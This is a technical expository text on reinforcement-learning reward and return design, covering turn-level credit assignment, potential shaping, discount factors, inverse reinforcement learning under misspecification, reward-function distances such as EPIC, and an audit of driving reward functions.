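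Rewarding steps can also change the goal. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every valid step gets 0.1. A correct five-step solution then gets 1.5, but a wrong one padded with 20 valid but pointless steps gets 2. Rewarding each step by the change in the estimated chance of success avoids this, because a pointless step doesn't change that chance. If the estimate starts at 0.4 and the last reward uses the true result, the rewards add up to 0.6 for a correct answer and −0.4 for a wrong one, regardless of the solution's length or the accuracy of the estimates in between (own working).

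This protection works only if the learner trains each step on later rewards as well as the step's own. If it used only the step's own reward, it would favour steps that make an unfinished solution look promising, even if the estimate later fell.

### Credit for each turn

In *Turns Matter*, Dong, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested turn-by-turn credit on models that watch a video and decide every few seconds whether to speak. A score for the whole interaction rewards good, timely answers and penalizes repetition and mistimed replies. The usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several interactions for the same video (four here), compares each score with the group's average, and gives every turn in an interaction the same credit. A pointless repetition therefore gets positive credit if an earlier answer was good enough to keep the interaction's score above average.

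For each turn, the TurnWise method calculates what the score would have been if the model had stayed silent afterwards. The reward for a turn is the change in this score. Suppose a good answer raises the score from 0 to 1.2, a repetition then lowers it to 1.0, and the group's average final score is 0.6. GRPO gives both turns a credit of 0.4, before scaling. TurnWise trains each turn on the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, minus the group's average for the same turn. For the repetition, the sum is −0.2, so if the group's average is 0.1, the credit is −0.3 (own working). The rewards always add up to the final score minus the score for complete silence, even though the repetition penalty is a ratio and cannot be split into one term per reply.

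Dong and colleagues trained a model with about 3 billion parameters in four ways, all using the same whole-interaction score. Besides turn credit, they tested giving every turn equal weight in the update. Without this change, GRPO gives long replies more weight than short ones, and far more than silence.

| Training | Answer quality and timing | Repetitive replies (%) | Timing on a second benchmark |
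|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | 39.60 | 6.08 | 17.72 |
| Shared credit, equal weights | 41.87 | 9.78 | 8.17 |
| Turn credit | 43.12 | 15.53 | 18.63 |
| Turn credit, equal weights | 43.56 | 5.98 | 21.59 |

Turn credit alone improved the answers but more than doubled the rate of repetition, which it was partly meant to discourage. The training records partly explain this increase. Of 2,972 repetitive replies, 722 had positive credit under the shared scheme, and turn credit made 432 of these negative. But the number with negative credit rose only from about 2,250 to 2,425, so roughly 260 repetitive replies must have lost their negative credit (own working). Equal weights brought repetition back down, but also made the model reply less often, on 37% of turns late in training instead of 62%.

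The experiment supports turn credit, but less firmly than the table suggests. Dong and colleagues also tried removing only part of the credit for earlier turns. With unequal weights, removing a quarter of it gave 44.50 for answer quality and timing, which was higher than the complete method's score. Repetition was 16.81%, 18.91%, 25.16% and 15.53% when they removed a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of it, respectively. This irregular pattern suggests that results vary a lot by chance between training runs.

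Scoring individual turns did not reliably beat scoring only the whole interaction. StreamPro, an earlier method, adds scores for single turns to a score for the whole but still gives all turns the same credit. On the first benchmark, with the smaller model, StreamPro scored 38.03 and whole-interaction scoring 39.60. With a model of about 4 billion parameters, StreamPro scored 34.67 and whole-interaction scoring 30.18. The two methods also reward different things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring turns. The results do fit Dong and colleagues' view that scoring turns and giving them separate credit are different choices.

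For some goals, an unfinished trace has no meaningful score. In Nasrin's work on persistence diagrams, a single edit can bring one diagram closer to its target, so rewarding each edit makes sense. When the goal is for a collection of diagrams to have a certain distribution, Nasrin assigns the reward to the complete trace.

### Equal returns, different speeds

Potential shaping can make learning much faster, although it adds no information about outcomes and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the example of the two loops from the gate, the far row is best when γ = 0.9. If each state's potential is its highest achievable value, the potentials are 9.47 at the gate, 10.53 at the end of the far row and 8.53 at the end of the near row. The shaped reward is then 0 + 0.9 × 10.53 − 9.47 = 0 for going to the far row and 1 + 0.9 × 8.53 − 9.47 = −0.8 for going to the near row. The robot can now tell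 that the far row is better by comparing two immediate rewards, instead of having to look two steps ahead (own working).

The catch is that the designer needs to know the values already. A short calculation makes this precise (own working). Let a learner with shaped rewards keep estimates V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Its temporal-difference error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV′(s′) − V′(s) = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

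which is the error of an ordinary learner with estimates V. A learner that starts from V′ = 0 with shaping therefore makes the same updates as one that starts from V = Φ without it, provided that both meet the same states and rewards. For this kind of learner, shaping is exactly as useful as a good first guess of the values, and a poor potential slows learning down just as a poor first guess would.

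Subtracting the mean reward, which Naik and other colleagues proposed in 2024 as *reward centring*, speeds up learning for a different reason. In the earlier expansion, the discounted value of a state is roughly g/(1−γ) plus its bias, where g is the average reward. At γ = 0.99, the far row's values are 99.5 from the gate and 100.5 from the end of the row. Nearly all of each value is the constant 100, which doesn't help in choosing between actions. Subtracting the mean reward of 1 from every reward reduces the values to −0.5 and 0.5.

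The effect on learning speed is clearest in a task with one state and a constant reward of 1. The state's value is 100, and a temporal-difference learner that starts from 0 with α = 0.1 needs about 2,300 updates to come within 10% of it. A centred learner has to estimate the mean reward, but a running average with the same learning rate comes within 10% of the mean after 22 updates, and the learner's value estimate is never wrong by more than about 1 (own working). Centring, like adding a constant to the reward, is safe in an endless task but can change the goal in a task that ends.

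Wang and colleagues go further and let the system learn how to combine the rewards. They start with a maze that has a single reward at the exit. If the exit is 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, the discounted return at the start is only 0.005 (own working), which barely reinforces the first correct moves. A return that didn't shrink the reward with distance would reinforce every move on the path equally.

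In Wang and colleagues' method, a second network takes the whole trace as input and assigns a weight to each reward. The agent updates its policy using the weighted sum. The system then estimates the updated policy's return under the original discounting and adjusts the weights so that the next update will increase that return more. They tested this in a maze of 64 cells with portals between its four rooms, and on 12 Atari video games with three random seeds each. They report clear advantages over standard training.

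The learner trains on the learned return, but the original return still measures success. Wang and colleagues require only that the two lead to the same best policy, not that they agree on every trace, and the method does not guarantee even that. They acknowledge that the Bellman equation may no longer hold, so temporal-difference learning may not work with the learned return. The weights also depend on the complete trace, so the learner cannot calculate them until the trace ends. The method may assign credit better, but it gives up the early feedback that motivated the split.

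### Lowering the discount factor

Lowering γ is a common way to make learning more stable. If the coin-toss rewards continue forever, the discounted return has a variance of 0.25/(1−γ²), which is 12.6 at γ = 0.99 and 1.3 at γ = 0.9 (own working). At γ = 0.9, the learner needs about a tenth as many traces to estimate the return to within the same error, and its estimates also converge faster.

But unlike shaping, or centring in an endless task, lowering γ changes the return function. At γ = 0.4, the robot at the gate prefers the near row, and more training makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. The setting λ in TD(λ) also trades noise against speed, but if the learner stores a separate value for each state, λ does not change the values that the estimates approach.

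Wang and colleagues describe several methods that vary γ during training, including one by Xu and colleagues that adjusts γ and λ automatically. Varying γ is reasonable if the designer treats it as a setting of the algorithm and judges the resulting policy by the original return. The learner's own score also uses the lowered γ, so the designer would have to count the apples to detect a mistake.

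## Inferring and comparing goals when the accumulation rule is uncertain

A designer who lowers γ to stabilise learning knows both values of γ, but someone who only watches the robot may know neither the rewards nor the rule that combines them. Suppose an observer sees the robot repeatedly choose a loop with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … over one with rewards 0, x, 0, x, …, and wants to infer x.

The comparison is the same as for the two rows of trees, with x in place of 2, so the choice shows only that x is at most 1/γ. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 infers that x is at most 1.11, one who assumes γ = 0.4 infers at most 2.5, and one who assumes the average return infers at most 1 (own working).

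If the robot has γ = 0.4 and x = 2, the observer who assumes γ = 0.9 has ruled out the true values. Watching more loops doesn't help, because every loop gives the same inequality.

The observer can work out both γ and x by changing the environment. The observer varies the first loop's payment, w, until the robot switches, which happens at w = γx. The observer then makes both loops last four steps, with w arriving at step 0 and x at step 3, and varies w again. The robot now switches at w = γ³x. If the two switching points are 1.8 and 1.458, dividing the second by the first gives γ² = 0.81, so γ = 0.9 and x = 2 (own working). This still assumes that the robot discounts at a constant rate and that the observer knows when each payment arrives.

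*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) relies on variation between agents instead. It assumes that the experts share one reward function but have different discount factors. With enough experts, one of its two algorithms can identify the reward function and all the discount factors. In practice, this algorithm matches the experts' behaviour only to within a tolerance, so more combinations of reward function and discount factors remain possible.

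### Inverse reinforcement learning with the wrong discount

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Any method needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. For example, it may assume that the agent always acts optimally, or that the agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most work on inverse reinforcement learning also assumes exponential discounting, although behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

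*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if potential shaping does not change the behaviour a behavioural model predicts, then using the wrong discount factor γ removes any guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The paper says that a γ close to the true one will presumably give similar policies, but later work by Skalse and Abate shows that this is not guaranteed, because even a small error in γ can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

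The two loops from the gate show why (own working). Suppose the robot has γ = 0.9 and gets rewards of 1, 0 on the near loop and 0, 2 on the far loop, so it chooses the far loop. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 can explain this choice with the true rewards, or by changing the near loop's rewards to 92, −100. With γ = 0.91, one trip around the near loop is still worth 92 − 0.91 × 100 = 1, and the far loop is worth 1.82. With the true γ, the near loop is worth 92 − 0.9 × 100 = 2 and the far loop 1.8. If the observer infers the changed rewards, a planner that combines them with the true γ therefore wrongly chooses the near loop.

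In general, shaping with an assumed discount γ̂ changes the true discounted return from state s_0 by

−Φ(s_0) + (γ̂ − γ)(Φ(s_1) + γΦ(s_2) + γ²Φ(s_3) + …).

The second part depends on the policy. However small γ̂ − γ is, large enough potentials can make this part outweigh the real rewards.

An algorithm that prefers small rewards would not choose 92 and −100, but that preference is an extra assumption that the robot's behaviour does not support. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes more generally that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, so we cannot infer from it how often ordinary algorithms go wrong.

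*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that when expert data are limited, assuming a discount factor γ below the true one can give a policy closer to the expert's. A lower γ reduces the error from estimating the reward with little data but increases the error from planning with the wrong horizon, so an intermediate value works best.

The two findings are compatible because imitating behaviour is easier than identifying a goal. Suppose the robot again has γ = 0.4 and x = 2, and an observer infers γ = 0.9 and x = 0.9. These values reproduce the robot's choice of the near row. But if a new path lets the robot collect the far row's apples on the way out, the robot will switch to the far row, since 2 is more than 1. The observer will predict that it stays with the near row, since 0.9 is less than 1 (own working).

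### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who learn a reward function often want to know how far it is from another one. Comparing their values directly can be misleading, since potential shaping can change every reward without changing the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this problem.

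EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. If two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, the potentials cancel and the standard forms are identical. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of transitions. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying either form by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

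The standard form contains γ, so the user has to choose one discount factor for both reward functions. At γ = 0.91, the rewards 1, 0 and 92, −100 for the near loop have a distance of 0, even though they lead to different choices at γ = 0.9. Equivalent reward functions can also appear different. If two reward functions differ by shaping with the true γ, but the user enters γ̂, their standard forms still differ by (γ − γ̂) times the deviation of the next state's potential from its mean (own working).

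EPIC also compares rewards without their accumulation rules. The apple count is at distance 0 from itself under any γ, but an owner who sums the apples and one who takes their mean have nearly opposite goals on the three orchard traces. The sums and means have a correlation of −0.84, which gives a distance of 0.96. Comparing returns on a common set of traces is therefore safer when the accumulation rule is uncertain (own working).

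Even with the right γ, two reward functions that differ in an important way may be only a small distance apart. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is *sound*. A distance is sound if it bounds how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward function instead of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

This can fail, as in the following case (own working). Whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to move to a good state, for a reward of 100, or a bad state, for −100. It also receives 1 for choosing left and −1 for choosing right. A second reward function is the same except that it swaps the rewards for left and right. With equal weight on all transitions, the two functions have a correlation of 0.9998 and a distance of 0.01. Yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other, because the agent can influence only the rewards for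 left and right.

The comparison also depends on the choice of transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on transitions unlike those in the training data, because the rewards may be inaccurate on such transitions.

### Reading a utility from published driving rewards

A published reward function gives R directly, but a reader still needs an accumulation rule to work out which behaviour it favours. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, ten of them in depth. They calculated returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, a car that stays parked, and a car that arrives safely.

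Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the other papers' authors. They then added up the rewards for each drive, filling gaps with stated assumptions, such as a route of 1 km when a paper did not give the length. They could do this for nine papers, but in the tenth, collisions appear to be impossible.

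Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher return to crashing halfway than to staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. For the other two functions, Knox and colleagues calculated the chance of arrival, p, at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

p·G(arrive) + (1−p)·G(crash) = G(parked).

The table shows both of these functions (Isele et al. and Cai et al.) and two of the seven (Toromanoff et al. and Min et al.).

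| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Distance per collision at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | none, since even a certain crash beats parking |
| Min and colleagues | 674 | 0 | 1,358 | none, since even a certain crash beats parking |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |

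For Isele and colleagues' function, p is 0.835, so it ranks driving above not driving even if one trip in seven ends in a crash. For Cai and colleagues' function, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, but the reward formula and the assumed speed give −2,342, which also yields their figure of 1.02 km (own working).

None of the nine functions requires safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as such a driver would be acceptable. The estimates are rough, but better assumptions about route lengths are unlikely to eliminate a difference that large.

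These faults are hard to see in the rewards for single steps. Toromanoff and colleagues' function gives a sensible-looking −1 for a collision, but the car can receive 1 for every tenth of a second at the desired speed, so the reward from half a drive easily outweighs the penalty. People can also easily say that a parked car is better than a crashed one, though few have an opinion on whether −1 is the right reward for one step. Another advantage of judging whole traces is that pairs of reward function and accumulation rule with the same returns always pass or fail together.

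The audit still depends on an accumulation rule. Knox and colleagues use the plain sum of rewards, although nearly all the papers use a discount in training, usually γ = 0.99. They regard the sum as the correct objective for tasks that end and the discount as an aid to learning.

Using the discount instead would not fix the functions in the table (own working). With γ = 0.99 per step, the threshold for Isele and colleagues' function rises only from 0.11 to about 0.14 km per collision. For Min and colleagues' function, the crash comes after 675 steps, or 22.5 seconds under Knox and colleagues' assumptions. At the start of the drive, discounting reduces the crash penalty from 10 to about 0.01, while the driving before the crash is worth about 100. The penalty counts almost in full only when the car is about to crash.

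All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the system learned a satisfactory policy. Their rewards therefore reflect the learning algorithm, including its discount factor, as well as the goal, so it would be unfair to infer that the researchers approve of crashes. Thirteen of the 19 reward functions also contained hints about how to drive, such as staying in the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues studied eight papers with such hints in depth and found none that separated the hints from the true reward.

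### What people compare in a partial trace

Asking people to choose between traces avoids some of these difficulties, but people can rarely watch a trace to its end. They usually compare short clips, and their choices can have several meanings. Suppose one clip shows the robot picking the last apple from a tree, and another shows it arriving at a tree with four apples. A person who counts only the rewards so far prefers the first clip, by 1 to 0, but a person who also counts the rewards to come may prefer the second, by 4 to 1. If a learner assumes that the second person counted only the rewards so far, it will infer that walking to a tree is worth more than picking an apple (own working).

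Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three possible scores for a clip:

- The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards in the clip.
- The *bootstrapped return* adds the value V that the person expects from the last state onwards.
- The *cumulative advantage* adds up how much worse each action is than the best one available, so a perfect clip scores 0.

In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from people's choices, assuming that those choices reflected partial returns. The learned rewards rose before later rewards arrived, which suggests that people had considered the future when choosing.

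The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data recovers a reward function that expresses the person's goal. In the row for cumulative advantage, the learner knows how the environment works, and "if correct" means the person must know this too.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
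| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage | if correct | if correct | if correct |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped model does at least as well as the others in every row. It includes the partial return as the special case in which V is 0 everywhere. Because it learns V separately from the rewards, it can also attribute a mistaken choice to a mistaken belief. For example, if a chess player prefers clips that end with the capture of the opponent's queen, the model can treat the capture as a sign of a likely win rather than as a goal.

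Marklund and Van Roy use an environment with two states, Good and Bad, to show how cumulative advantage can fail. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying in Good gives a reward of −ε, where ε is small and positive, moving from Good gives 0, and either action in Bad gives −1. If ε is 0.1, staying in Good forever averages −0.1 per step and moving at every step averages −0.5 (own working), so staying is better.

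If people compare single steps by partial return, they tend to prefer leaving Good over staying there, because leaving gives a reward of 0 and staying gives −0.1. These preferences reflect only immediate reward, but a learner that assumes cumulative advantage interprets them as judgments about all the consequences. It therefore infers that leaving is better in the long run, and the agent moves from Good to Bad.

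A learner that assumes partial return can fail in the opposite way. Suppose action a has a reward of 0 and ends in a state worth 1, while action a′ has a reward of 0.5 and ends in a state worth −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so people tend to choose a. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the learner assigns the higher reward to a, even when the people's beliefs are accurate.

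Marklund and Van Roy tested the bootstrapped model with simulated people on a grid of 25 cells. Two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels.

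The simulated people made choices exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment does not show that real people do. The model also fixes the accumulation rule. It defines the person's goal as the highest average reward, with ties broken by bias, and it adds up the rewards within a clip without discounting. A person who discounts would give a two-step clip the score r_0 + γr_1 + γ²V. In general, no choice of undiscounted rewards and values reproduces such scores for clips of every length (own working). Separating goals from beliefs therefore does not determine how the person weighs early rewards against late ones.

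### Learning a utility over returns

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) learn part of the accumulation rule. They take the reward function as known and assume that the agent maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where U is an unknown increasing function. In their terms, the reward describes the task and U describes the agent's attitude to risk. The sum and U together form an accumulation function.

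Such an agent's choices can depend on what it has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a certain 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble if they already have 1,000 euros from earlier steps, but not if they have nothing. They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point of a five-step task with money as the reward, and ten people's answers depended on the amount earned so far. This is evidence against models that ignore past rewards, but hypothetical choices from such a small group cannot show that U is the right explanation.

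Where nothing is random, U has no effect on the best policy, because the trace with the largest total also has the largest U. Behaviour in such an environment therefore reveals nothing about U. Even with chance, one environment is usually not enough to identify U. Suppose the orchard's owner prefers a certain 3 apples to an even chance of 5 or 1. Both U(G) = √G and U(G) = log(1+G) are consistent with this choice. A choice between a certain 5 apples and an even chance of 24 or none would distinguish them, because the gamble has the higher expected U under the square root (2.45 against 2.24) but the lower under the logarithm (1.61 against 1.79; own working).

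Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities that fit the same behaviour may share no best policy once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. The two utilities can also assign substantially different values to the same policy in the original environment. Observing behaviour in several environments narrows the set of utilities that fit. Observing all the best deterministic policies for every possible set of transitions and rewards identifies U uniquely, but no real observer could collect that much data.

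The method also needs more precise rewards than ordinary planning does. Adding 24 to every return does not change the choices of an agent that maximises the expected total. With the logarithm, however, the certain 5 becomes 29, the gamble becomes 48 or 24, and the gamble is now better (own working). For the same reason, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) warn in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that potential shaping may no longer preserve the best policy once a non-linear utility applies to the total.

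A function U of the total reward cannot represent every accumulation rule. The reward lists (3) and (1, 1, 1) have the same total, so U must give them the same score, but averaging would score them 3 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli describe learning the reward and U together as the most interesting and difficult version of the problem, and they leave it for later work. The problem would be even harder if we also did not know whether the agent uses a sum, a mean or a discounted sum.

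Vamplew and colleagues suggest a way to avoid some of this inference. They argue that the choice between a sum, a discounted sum and an average is up to the designer or user, not a property of the environment. They propose training policies for many values of γ in parallel and letting the user choose among the results. In the gate example, this would produce only two policies, one for each row of trees. The owner could watch both and choose one without specifying a discount factor.
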